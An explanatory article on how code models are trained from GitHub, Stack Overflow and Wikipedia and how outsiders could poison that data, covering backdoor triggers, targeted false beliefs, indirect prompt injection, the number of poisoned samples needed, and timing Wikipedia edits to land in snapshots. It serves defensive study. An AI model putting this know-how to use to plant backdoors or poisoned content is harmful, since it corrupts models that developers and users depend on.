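# Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Overflow as training sources for code models, and the data poisoning they expose them to

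## What code models learn from, and what data poisoning is

A code model is a language model trained to write, complete or explain program code. It learns from a training corpus, a collection of text and code that its developers assemble, much of it from public websites. Programmers publish their projects on GitHub and answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow, while Wikipedia supplies general prose. People with no tie to the developer write nearly everything on these sites, and almost anyone can contribute. Data poisoning exploits this openness by placing material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves.

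Code models are now part of everyday programming tools. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists code completion, translation, repair and generation among their tasks, and GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the products. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a programmer needs from such a tool changes from moment to moment. Someone halfway through a function wants the next line or the missing middle of a block, while someone planning a new feature would rather describe it in English and get back code that runs. Coding agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly, go further by running the model's output, reading files and error messages, and feeding the results back in. According to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), agents went from research idea to widely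 used tool in about a year and a half.

### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

All of these tools write code by repeatedly predicting the next token. Software first splits the text into tokens, short strings that may be a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. After the opening of a Python loop, `for i in`, the token `range` gets a high probability and `banana` a very low one. The tool picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it has a line or a whole file.

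Those probabilities come mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training program runs through the corpus and at each position compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its predictions, so that the real token becomes slightly more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, training pushes down the quantity

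L = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to T.

The formula has no term for truth, safety or good practice. Training on a file that uses an insecure setting shifts the weights toward that setting, while training on files that avoid it shifts them away, and the model's eventual suggestion depends on the combined effect of such examples. Many code models also learn to fill gaps. The developer splits a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, and the model learns to predict the middle from the other two parts. This training doesn't account for truth, safety or good practice either.

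Fine-tuning is later training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A freshly pretrained "base" model only continues text, so developers fine-tune it on pairs of an instruction and a good response to make it answer requests. Unlike a pretraining corpus, this dataset is small enough to inspect, but it can still contain public material. Chang and colleagues describe a technique named OSS-Instruct, in which a model receives real open-source snippets and generates an instruction for each. A developer who screens only the pretraining corpus could let the same public code in again at this stage.

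### What an attacker might want

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the adversary tampers directly with the weights or the training process. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses "poisoning" more broadly, for any attack on training or fine-tuning. The narrower usage suits public websites better, because a website account doesn't give anyone access to a model's weights. A poisoned sample is a document, file or answer that someone plants to poison the training data.

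An example from encryption helps distinguish the possible aims of poisoning. Common ciphers such as AES encrypt data in blocks of fixed size, and the programmer has to choose a mode, the rule for handling successive blocks. The outdated ECB mode encrypts every block separately, so identical blocks of plaintext produce identical blocks of ciphertext, and someone who cannot decrypt a file can still see where its contents repeat. CBC, a safer mode, hides this repetition by making each block also depend on the one before it. *You Autocomplete Me*, a 2021 study of poisoned code completion by Schuster, Song and colleagues, uses ECB as one of its test cases partly because programmers already make the mistake of choosing it unprompted, which also means that a tool suggesting ECB does not look broken.

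The crudest aim is general damage, which means adding enough bad material to make all the model's suggestions worse, including those for encryption. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and the earliest known attacks were of this kind. From 2006 onward, researchers showed how to spoil systems that recognised computer worms, and then spam filters. They trained the filters on spam full of words from legitimate mail until the filters blocked legitimate mail too. General damage shows up in the performance figures that every developer watches. It may also require poisoning a large share of the data, which makes it an unpromising plan against a web-sized corpus.

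A false belief or a preference is narrower. The model writes good code and answers most questions correctly, but it is wrong or biased on one subject. For example, it lists ECB first whenever a programmer has to choose an encryption mode, or it recommends one company's library over a better one. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, describes a competitor who creates falsified documents so that a model repeats them. The nearest NIST term is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. Such a fault barely changes broad performance scores. A tester finds it by asking about the right subject, which is not hard with ECB because a security review would cover encryption anyway.

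A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. In the running example, the model correctly proposes CBC in nearly every file, and proposes ECB only in files that belong to one particular project. The trigger can be a rare word, but *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists whole sentences and even styles of writing. Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and also check that the model behaves normally without the trigger. Because it does, a developer's tests can cover the right subject and still miss the backdoor if none of them includes the trigger.

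The boundary between a preference and a backdoor is not sharp. Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" for any code where the attacker wants the bad suggestion to appear. By that definition, a model that suggests ECB wherever an encryption mode is needed also has a trigger, though a very common one. For someone testing a model, it is useful to know how often ordinary tests would happen to include the trigger.

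Data poisoning also requires intent. Many programmers have published code that uses ECB without meaning any harm, and a model can learn the habit from them. Because the output looks the same whether or not an attacker was involved, a bad suggestion is weak evidence of poisoning until someone traces it to the training data behind it.

### The outsider's position

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows and can do. For public training sources, the attacker to consider is an outsider with an ordinary account, who can publish a project on GitHub, post an answer on Stack Overflow or edit an article on Wikipedia. The outsider cannot access the training pipeline (the programs that collect, clean and order the data and train the model on it) and cannot see or alter what later users type. Schuster and colleagues likewise describe a data poisoner who can add files to public repositories (project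 folders with their file histories) but cannot otherwise affect the training. They add that a code-completion model draws on thousands of repositories, and that each owner can change the files in their own. The attacker does not need to know the model's exact design.

The outsider also has little information to work with. Developers seldom announce in advance which repositories, answers or articles they will collect, on what day, or what their filters will remove. They get Wikipedia, for example, through snapshots, which are copies of the site fixed at one time, rather than through a live feed. The developer must then assemble the corpus, train the model and release it, so months may pass before the outsider sees any effect, or sees none and cannot tell why. This makes trial and error slow. But publishing costs almost nothing, and an item that fails to reach one corpus may still be online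 when the next developer collects data.

Most experiments leave out the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted item ends up in the final training corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples at will. That is a sensible way to measure what poisoned samples do once they are in the corpus, but it doesn't measure how many would get there. If the inclusion probability were one in ten, an outsider who needed 250 samples in the corpus would have to plant about 2,500. If the corpus builder reduced it to one in a thousand, the outsider would have to plant about 250,000.

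Some attackers have more power than this outsider. An employee could change the data after cleaning, and a supplier could hand over a model with tampered weights. Fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate this group, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less. Careful collection from GitHub doesn't prevent any of these attacks, so developers need other controls, such as restricted access and checks on suppliers.

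### Poisoning rate and absolute number

Two ways of measuring the amount of poison lead to different conclusions about large models. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. The absolute number is simply the count of poisoned samples. If n samples with an average length of ℓ tokens go into a corpus of D tokens, the rate is

r = nℓ / D.

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a poisoned sample averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. In their main series, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (one of the model's weights), a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The table applies the formula to the four model sizes they trained. The last column shows how many samples of that length would make up 0.1% of the data, a rate that earlier research had assumed.

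| Parameters | Training tokens | Rate for 250 samples | Samples needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, a bigger corpus protects the model, because clean text dilutes the poison. An outsider who could place 7,100 poisoned samples in the smallest model's training data would need to place more than twenty times as many in the largest model's. One estimate, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, gives 11 trillion training tokens for a model of 520 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take about six and a half million samples. On this view, the danger to the largest models is mostly theoretical.

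If the absolute number of poisoned documents is what matters, a larger training set gives no such protection. The attacker still needs the same number of documents, while the developer, in search of more text, collects from more places that the attacker can write to. The absolute number could plausibly matter because larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which works against the dilution. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that it does, for models of up to 13 billion parameters and the simple behaviours they tested.

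The choice of measure also affects the corpus builder's own checks. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen documents from the 260-billion-token corpus, and its other documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, they have about a 1.6% chance of seeing even one of 250 poisoned samples. Random reading is therefore a fair way to estimate a corpus's general quality but is unlikely to find a few hundred bad files. Comparing studies also requires knowing whether each rate counts tokens or documents, since a handful of very long files can make up a much larger share of the tokens than of the documents.

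### Malicious text that an agent reads while working

Public text can also mislead a model after training. A coding agent fixing a bug may open a project's documentation, a web page or a comment thread, any of which could contain instructions that an attacker wrote for agents to find. The language model receives the user's request and the text it looks up as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow the attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and class it as an attack on a deployed model, separate from attacks on training.

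Data poisoning changes a model's weights, so the fault appears in every copy of the model whenever the conditions for it arise. Malicious text that an agent reads changes its behavior in that session but does not change the weights. It can still do serious harm, because the agent may run code or send data elsewhere before anyone notices, and any files it altered stay altered. The attacker sees the results at once, and removing the text protects sessions that have not yet read it. Removing a poisoned file from GitHub does not fix a model that has already trained on it, so the developer has to retrain the model or find another way to correct it.

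Published sources do not always observe this difference. Some systems look up documents in a database before the model answers. Vassilev and colleagues list planting documents in such a database under indirect prompt injection but call it "knowledge base poisoning", although no training takes place. OWASP includes prompt injection among its example scenarios for data poisoning. A headline about a "poisoned" coding assistant may therefore describe either kind of attack. The same repository can also be used for both attacks, if an agent reads it this week and a developer collects it to train next year's model. It passes through the corpus builder's filters only in the second case.

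## Why model builders take text and code from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Suppose a developer wants a model to handle encryption properly. Wikipedia's article on block cipher modes explains in ordinary prose why ECB leaks patterns. On Stack Overflow, programmers post encryption code that doesn't work, and other programmers tell them what is wrong with it. GitHub has whole programs that encrypt files, showing the call to the cipher alongside the code that reads the file, stores the key and handles errors. A model trained on only one of these sites would miss much of what the other two offer.

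### What each site supplies

GitHub mainly contributes code in context. The best-documented collection of it is The Stack v2, which BigCode, an open research collaboration run by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built to train its StarCoder2 code models. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), BigCode took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch and kept each repository's files together so that a model could learn how they refer to one another. Its filters removed machine-generated code, among other things, but BigCode didn't compile or run the repository files, so the assumption that most of this code works is reasonable but untested.

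Training data records a project's history mainly through pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes. A pull request in the StarCoder2 data includes the title and description, the code before the change, the changed lines and the reviewers' comments. The data leaves out pull requests that a project did not approve or merge. A model can learn from these records how programmers revise code and what reviewers object to. Issues, the threads where users report bugs and request features, add descriptions of faults in everyday language.

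Stack Overflow adds explanation. Several people may answer a question, readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that this question-and-answer format fits the way people commonly use language models. Lozhkov and colleagues put the answers in random order and print each one's score beside it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, includes Stack Exchange, the network of sites that Stack Overflow belongs to. It puts the accepted answer first and sorts the rest by votes. Neither corpus excludes answers for low scores, so a model trains on badly rated answers as well as good ones, though it may learn to tell them apart.

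Wikipedia is the broadest of the three and the easiest for a code model to do without. It has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). BigCode trained all three sizes of StarCoder2 on Stack Overflow but left Wikipedia out of the data for the smallest, reasoning that a model with little capacity should see less varied material.

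Developers of general models also want code from GitHub, to make their models better at programming and possibly at reasoning. Kandpal and colleagues write that training on code improves both. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* calls the evidence on reasoning ambiguous, but considers better programming reason enough to include code.

### Downloads, licences and reuse

Developers can use bulk copies of all three sites instead of crawling millions of pages. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes database dumps of Wikipedia. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, regularly copies public repositories from GitHub, and GH Archive records public events there, such as new issues and comments. Stack Exchange used to publish dumps of Stack Overflow through the Internet Archive. The material also has a regular structure, so software can separate a question from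 its answers, or strip the markup from a Wikipedia article, with far less guesswork than an arbitrary web page requires.

Many developers download a corpus that someone else has already cleaned instead of starting from these copies. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls the Stack datasets the most influential resource for pretraining code models. Some of the data in use is old. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on StarCoderData, a 250-billion-token dataset whose makers stopped processing removal requests in February 2023. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus named Dolma 3. Its code derives from The Stack v2, which BigCode built from a September 2023 copy of the Software Heritage archive, and its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023.

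This reuse can hinder or help an attacker. A file planted on GitHub today cannot reach a model through a copy made in 2023. But a poisoned file that was already in that copy and got past the filters could be in several corpora by now.

Open licences also make the sites legally attractive. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange use Creative Commons licences that let anyone copy the text, even commercially, if they credit the authors and share adaptations on the same terms. On GitHub, each project's owner chooses the licence. Permissive licences such as MIT require little beyond credit, while copyleft licences such as the GPL require people who distribute a modified version to give recipients the same freedoms. According to Kandpal and colleagues, GitHub's terms of service give issues and pull-request comments the same licence as their repository.

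The first version of The Stack contained only permissively licensed code. In the second, Lozhkov and colleagues also included files for which they found no licence. They had no repository-level licence information for about 97% of repositories, so they ran a licence-detection tool on the files. Authors normally keep all rights to code published without a licence, so *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) is too generous when it attributes the second version's wide use partly to permissive licensing. Even a stated licence can be wrong, because people sometimes republish others' work under terms they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering.

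BigCode also let programmers withdraw their code. Before training StarCoder2, it removed 1,561 repositories at the request of 91 users and organisations. None of these checks protects against poisoning. A licence sets out who may copy a file but doesn't show that the code is safe, and the author of a poisoned file has no reason to ask for its removal.

### How much of a corpus comes from each site

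Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen because developers have added far more data from other sources. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and a collection of books supplied the rest. In The Pile, a widely used open corpus from 2020, Wikipedia made up only 1.5% of the bytes.

The table gives shares for three later corpora, calculated in most cases from the sizes that their builders published.

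| Corpus and stage | What the share counts | GitHub code | GitHub issues and pull requests | Stack Overflow or Stack Exchange | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, largest model | Tokens, without repeats | 84.9% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.67% |
| Common Pile, as collected | Bytes | 63.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Common Pile, as used in training | Tokens, with repeats | 13.0% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.6% |
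| Dolma 3, available pool | Documents | 1.7% | no separate source | no separate source | 0.067% |
| Dolma 3, as used in training | Tokens, with repeats | 6.9% | no separate source | no separate source | 0.04% |

The Wikipedia column slightly overcounts Wikipedia, because the Common Pile figures cover eight Wikimedia projects, including Wiktionary and Wikinews, and the Dolma 3 figures include Wikibooks. The table counts data from a site only where builders named that site as a source. It therefore misses any pages from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, or copies of them on other sites, that came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies 76% of Dolma 3's training tokens.

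A source's share of a dataset depends on the stage at which it is measured and the unit used. Code makes up 63% of the Common Pile as collected but 13% of what its models trained on. Kandpal and colleagues kept only code in selected languages that a classifier rated educational and well documented, which cut it from 4.8 terabytes to 260 gigabytes, and then repeated other sources more often. In the pool that *Olmo 3*'s developers drew from, Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for 0.067% of the documents but only 0.04% of the tokens, because their entries average about 550 tokens and documents across the pool average more than 900.

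Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) cite the 0.067% figure in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* to argue that earlier poisoning research concentrated on a very small part of the data. This is fair for general-purpose corpora, since 97% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool come from Common Crawl. But Wikipedia is still large enough to matter, and its share of StarCoder2's tokens is more than ten times as large. If an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples, the size of the source hardly limits the attacker. The 250 samples that Souly and colleagues used would be about one in 27,000 of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents in the Dolma 3 pool.

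Model builders can give a small source more influence by repeating it during training. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate small model on each of their sources that was large enough, compared the results, and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. They therefore used Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia projects six times each in a training run of one trillion tokens, but The Stack v2 only twice. They finished with a "cool-down", a short last stage on selected sources in which the adjustments to the model's weights shrink toward zero. The Stack v2 supplied 17% of the tokens in that stage, and Stack Exchange and Wikimedia about 15% each. The model would have trained on a poisoned answer in the Stack Exchange data six times, although repeating one text six times may teach a model less than six different texts would.

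Other builders make different choices. The training mix for *Olmo 3* contains only about two-thirds as many Wikipedia tokens as were available, but it repeats code. The institute's first corpus held 342 billion tokens from GitHub, according to *OLMo* (2024). For Dolma 3, the developers started from a more selective set of 137 billion tokens and used it about three times, for a total of 409 billion. Stricter selection makes it harder for a poisoned file to get in, but the model now trains several times on any file that does.

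Wikipedia can also influence which other web pages enter the training data. A quality classifier scores pages by their resemblance to a set of good examples, and the developer keeps or repeats the pages that score well. When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, the good examples included Wikipedia, so pages from any site that read like encyclopedia articles had a better chance of selection. The classifier for *Olmo 3* instead learned from chats, instructions with responses, and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, so it probably favours pages that read like a helpful reply. Both classifiers' preferences come from the general style of many thousands of texts, so one planted article would hardly change them.

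### Access in 2026

Wikipedia's text is free to download and reuse under a Creative Commons licence, but large companies increasingly pay for more reliable delivery. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners alongside Google and several smaller firms. Partners can request single articles, download hourly snapshots or receive edits as they happen. DeepLearning.AI's article *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* attributes the deals to the load from automated crawlers, which now make more requests to Wikipedia than human readers do. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, blames those gathering AI training data for soaring server costs. Faster delivery also means that an edit can reach a developer before volunteers have reviewed it.

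Stack Overflow has also made paid agreements with AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, and its data has become harder for everyone else to get. Kandpal and colleagues report that Stack Exchange stopped sending its dumps to the Internet Archive in July 2024. Users must now log in to each site and request a personal download link, which they can't do for sites that have closed. The new files also lack many questions that were in earlier dumps and are still visible online. Kandpal and colleagues therefore combined the last official release with dumps that volunteers had uploaded in December 2024.

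Programmers ask far fewer new questions on Stack Overflow than they did before AI assistants became common. The old answers remain useful for established languages and long-lived problems, such as choosing an encryption mode, but the supply of explained, voted answers about new libraries is shrinking. An old answer may also recommend something that has since become unsafe, and fewer people now visit the site who could notice and correct it. Stack Overflow is therefore becoming an archive for corpus builders, though anyone can still add to it.

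GitHub's terms let other users view public repositories and copy them within the site, while wider reuse depends on the owner's licence. GitHub also announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on what users type into its Copilot assistant and what the assistant returns, unless they opt out. The change covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not Business and Enterprise. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026* reports that the data includes file names, repository structures and feedback. GitHub may share it with Microsoft, its owner, but not with other companies that supply AI models. Anyone can open a free account, so outsiders' text could also enter training this way, and outside developers and researchers cannot download or inspect the data.

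There is no equivalent of the table above for closed models. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose how they developed them. Some companies, including the makers of Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder, released their models' weights but not their training data. Outsiders therefore could not tell which repositories these models were trained on, how old the copies were, how often each source was repeated or what the filters had removed. Wikimedia's list of partners helps little, because the companies it identifies as paying for Wikipedia's content may use that content to answer search queries rather than to train models.

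### Licensed, synthetic and commissioned code

The smallest change for a developer who worries about public sources is to keep using the same sites but accept only openly licensed material. The Common Pile shows that this can work. Kandpal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens of such text. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that software marks by running the answers, the model solved 36.5% when allowed ten attempts at each. The best of five older models with similar budgets and unlicensed data solved 27.6%. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of about the same size, reached 94.5%, but it had trained on 36 times as much text. The comparison with the older models is fairer, and it suggests that giving up unlicensed text need not make a model worse at programming.

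A strict licensing policy does not stop outsiders from contributing to the training data. It excludes most of the ordinary web, so a developer who follows it relies more on the big open sites. GitHub, Stack Exchange and Wikimedia together supplied about 41% of the tokens in that training run.

Buying data has similar limits. A paid agreement with Stack Overflow brings support and legal certainty, but the same volunteers wrote the answers. Software companies that sold their private code would know who wrote it, and outsiders could not add to it. But that code would be expensive and probably narrower, mostly covering a few kinds of business software. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying even low wages to the people who wrote pretraining text would cost billions of dollars.

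Synthetic code, which a model or another program generates, is easy to produce and can be aimed at gaps in the training data. StarCoder2's data includes over 200,000 examples in less common languages that software translated from Python and checked with unit tests, which verify that code gives the right result. These tests can miss insecure code. For example, a test that encrypts a file, decrypts it and compares the result with the original will pass with either ECB or CBC. Synthetic code also still depends on public code. The translated functions came from existing Python, and a model that has learned to favour ECB can use it in every example it writes. Kandpal and colleagues avoided model-written text because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model that learned from unlicensed work.

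Commissioned code has known authors, and a second programmer can review it before it goes into the corpus, but programmers can't write enough of it. A very productive programmer might finish 1,000 lines a day, at ten tokens a line, for 250 days a year. At that rate, it would take 310,000 programmers a year to write the 775 billion tokens of repository code in StarCoder2's largest training set. Small, carefully made datasets are more useful late in training. *Olmo 3* kept exercises and sample conversations out of the main pretraining stage and used them afterwards, partly because even with synthetic generation there was seldom enough to make a difference at that scale.

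A developer could pay specialists to write a few thousand correct examples of encryption code and fine-tune the model on them. That may well fix an ordinary tendency to suggest ECB. It is less certain to remove a backdoor, because the specialists don't know the trigger and their examples are unlikely to contain it.

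## Taking in Wikipedia: snapshots, reverted edits and the gap between them

Corpus builders usually take Wikipedia from a snapshot because the site forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The main snapshot files contain each page's metadata and its wikitext, the markup that editors type. The Wikimedia Foundation limits each IP address to three connections at a time, according to its *Wikimedia Downloads* page. Wikimedia Enterprise also provides snapshots of the finished web pages to anyone with a free account.

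On the live site, meanwhile, an edit becomes visible to all readers as soon as someone submits it, according to *HelloFresh* (2024), which presents a test for language models based partly on Wikipedia edits. Most pages accept edits from people without an account, though Wikipedia protects some against vandalism. Other users check edits afterwards and can revert bad ones, restoring the earlier text. They reverted about 300,000 of the roughly 7 million edits made in January 2024, or 4%.

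Suppose someone changes the article on block cipher modes to recommend ECB for encrypting files, and a volunteer restores the correct text ten minutes later. If Wikimedia's software copied the article during those ten minutes, the snapshot will contain the bad version despite the revert. The next snapshot will be correct, but anyone who has already downloaded the earlier one will still have the bad text. Developers can keep using a snapshot for years. Dolma 3, from 2025, uses Wikipedia text from March 2023.

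### Frontrunning

Wikimedia copies each article for the snapshot at a particular moment, and most bad edits are missed because they aren't live then. A vandal who ignores the schedule can only get an edit into the snapshot by chance. In frontrunning, an attacker makes an edit shortly before the article is copied, so that the snapshot keeps it even if editors soon revert it. The attacker has to know roughly when Wikimedia will copy the article, and editors must not remove the bad text before then.

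Carlini and colleagues found that English Wikipedia met both conditions in 2022. Wikimedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each run took nearly a day and went much like the one before. The researchers considered it unethical to plant bad edits and time the reverts, so they measured how quickly editors react from the public record of edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reverts by phrases that editors often use in their comments, and assumed that each revert removed the edit just before it. If the bad edit was older, this method underestimates how long it lasted. Half of the reverts came within five minutes, but about 32% took more than an hour.

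Carlini and colleagues then estimated, article by article, the chance that a well-timed bad edit would be made before Wikimedia copied the article and not be reverted first. The average over English Wikipedia was 6.5%. The paper describes this as the share of articles that an attacker could have poisoned, but it is also the chance that a single well-timed edit reaches the snapshot, though not necessarily the training data. They put the average time to a revert at 2.5 hours, and with two snapshots a month, about 365 hours passed between copies of an article. An edit made at a random time therefore had roughly a 0.7% chance of reaching the snapshot, about a tenth of the chance with good timing.

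The same arithmetic shows that snapshots contain bad edits even when nobody is attacking them. In January 2024, editors were reverting about 400 edits an hour. If each edit lasted 2.5 hours, about a thousand edits that editors would later revert were live at any moment, and a snapshot would have included them. Many were probably jokes, honest mistakes or one side of a dispute, and a thousand edits among millions of articles hardly affect a model. But a corpus builder should not assume that a snapshot contains only text that Wikipedia's editors have accepted.

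### What the 6.5% leaves out

The estimate of 6.5% of articles ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on addresses that misbehave, which Carlini and colleagues expected to keep an attacker well below that figure. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, although they thought an attacker with more historical data could do about as well. Conversely, they lowered the estimate by allowing only one attempt per article and by assuming the worse time for the attacker wherever they were unsure when Wikimedia had copied an article.

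Bans and rate limits matter most for attacks that need many samples. At an inclusion probability of 6.5%, getting the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used into one snapshot would take about 3,850 bad edits to different articles, all made within about a day. Editors reverted about 9,700 edits a day in January 2024, so this would be a sudden 40% increase in their work that would be hard to miss. An attacker who changed only the block cipher article would not stand out, but the false claim would then appear in one training document, among many others that contradict it.

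Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions and found that 22 were easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Wikimedia can copy small editions quickly, and they change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. Low estimates don't necessarily mean that an edition is safer. In editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the researchers could not tell very precisely when Wikimedia had copied an article, and their cautious method therefore produced very low estimates. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they couldn't get the necessary snapshots.

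These differences matter more for multilingual models than for code models, whose training prose is mostly English. Developers have fewer other sources of text in smaller languages, and Google trained the multilingual version of its BERT model entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. If an edition is both easier to poison and a larger part of the corpus, each factor increases the effect of the other.

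These figures describe what an attacker could have done. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real case in which someone had poisoned a web-scale dataset, through Wikipedia or any other source. Before publishing, they reported the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it.

### Two proposed defences

Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes that Wikimedia could make. The first is to copy articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a particular one will come up. An attacker would have to keep the bad text in place for the whole run to be certain of success. If a bad edit lasts Δ hours on average and the run takes W hours, the share of articles that this protects is

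1 − Δ / W.

With Δ = 2.5 and W = 24, that comes to about 89.5%.

This is probably too optimistic, because the average of 2.5 hours does not fit well with the paper's other figures. About 10% of reverts take more than a day, which adds at least 2.4 hours to the average. Another 22% take between an hour and a day, which brings the average to more than 2.6 hours even if each took only an hour. So the real average must be higher, perhaps much higher, and the protection weaker. The formula also assumes that a bad edit stays reverted, but an attacker could restore it from another account.

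Shuffling the articles would not make things worse, even though random order leaves 10.5% of them unprotected and the estimate for the existing system was only 6.5%. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate of what an attacker could achieve and the 10.5% is a plain average.

The second defence is a hold-back period. Wikimedia would copy an article, wait, apply any reverts that trusted editors had made in the meantime, and only then publish the copy. Carlini and colleagues considered this the more comprehensive of the two. By their figures, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

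The restriction to trusted editors is necessary because anyone can revert an edit. Without it, an attacker could wait until Wikimedia had copied a correct paragraph on encryption, then get it removed from the snapshot by reverting the edit that added it. But the rule also slows the process, because ordinary users make many good reverts that someone would have to confirm.

Neither defence works against an edit that nobody reverts. The 50% and the 90% are shares of the edits that somebody eventually reverted, because the researchers could time only those. Their data therefore leaves out any false sentence that every editor overlooked. Such a sentence would be in the snapshot whatever the order of copying, and a hold-back period would end without a reversion to apply. It might differ only slightly from the truth, or be wrong about something that few readers know well. Carlini and colleagues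 also raise the possibility of gradual changes that look valid to a human reviewer and affect only a model.

Pages with few regular editors have a similar problem. The averages come mostly from busy articles, which get the most edits and corrections. On a page about an obscure software library, a crude error could remain for weeks, long after a one-day hold-back period had ended. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this limit for less active articles and for languages with fewer moderators. A longer wait would catch more errors but make the snapshot older, and no fixed wait suits both heavily watched and unwatched pages.

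### What Wikimedia changed in 2026

Wikimedia has since rebuilt the system that produces the snapshots. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), an entry on its developers' public task tracker, records a decision of 12 January 2026 to publish a new set of files alongside the old ones. The new set is called MediaWiki Content File Exports, after the software that runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia also cut the schedule to one snapshot a month. The run that users expected on 20 January never started, and one complained that this had broken his software without warning.

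The downloads page describes the old XML dumps as deprecated, meaning they still exist but people should stop relying on them. The developers' decision was narrower. One of them explained on the ticket that the change affected only two of the old XML files, and that there was no plan to remove the one containing the articles.

| File | What it contains | Status since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content File Exports, current | Latest version of each page | New, recommended |
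| Content File Exports, history | Every version of each page | New, recommended |
| `pages-meta-current` (old XML) | Latest version of each page | Deprecated |
| `pages-meta-history` (old XML) | Every version of each page | Deprecated |
| `pages-articles` (old XML) | Articles, templates, file descriptions and main project pages | Continues |
| SQL tables | Data about pages, such as their categories | Continue |

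In *SQL metadata files problem*, a bot operator called The Anome thought that Wikimedia had stopped producing the SQL tables too. A developer replied that it still produces them, but only on the 1st of the month instead of the 1st and the 20th.

Wikimedia seems to have made these changes for reasons other than preventing poisoning. The January ticket gives stability as the reason for preferring the new files. An earlier ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, explains that the new system would let Wikimedia guarantee a level of service and switch off the old XML export. Neither ticket mentions random order or a hold-back period. The monthly schedule halves an attacker's opportunities each year, but the date is still fixed and public, so each snapshot is no safer than before. A bad edit that gets into a snapshot also now stays in the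 latest version for a month.

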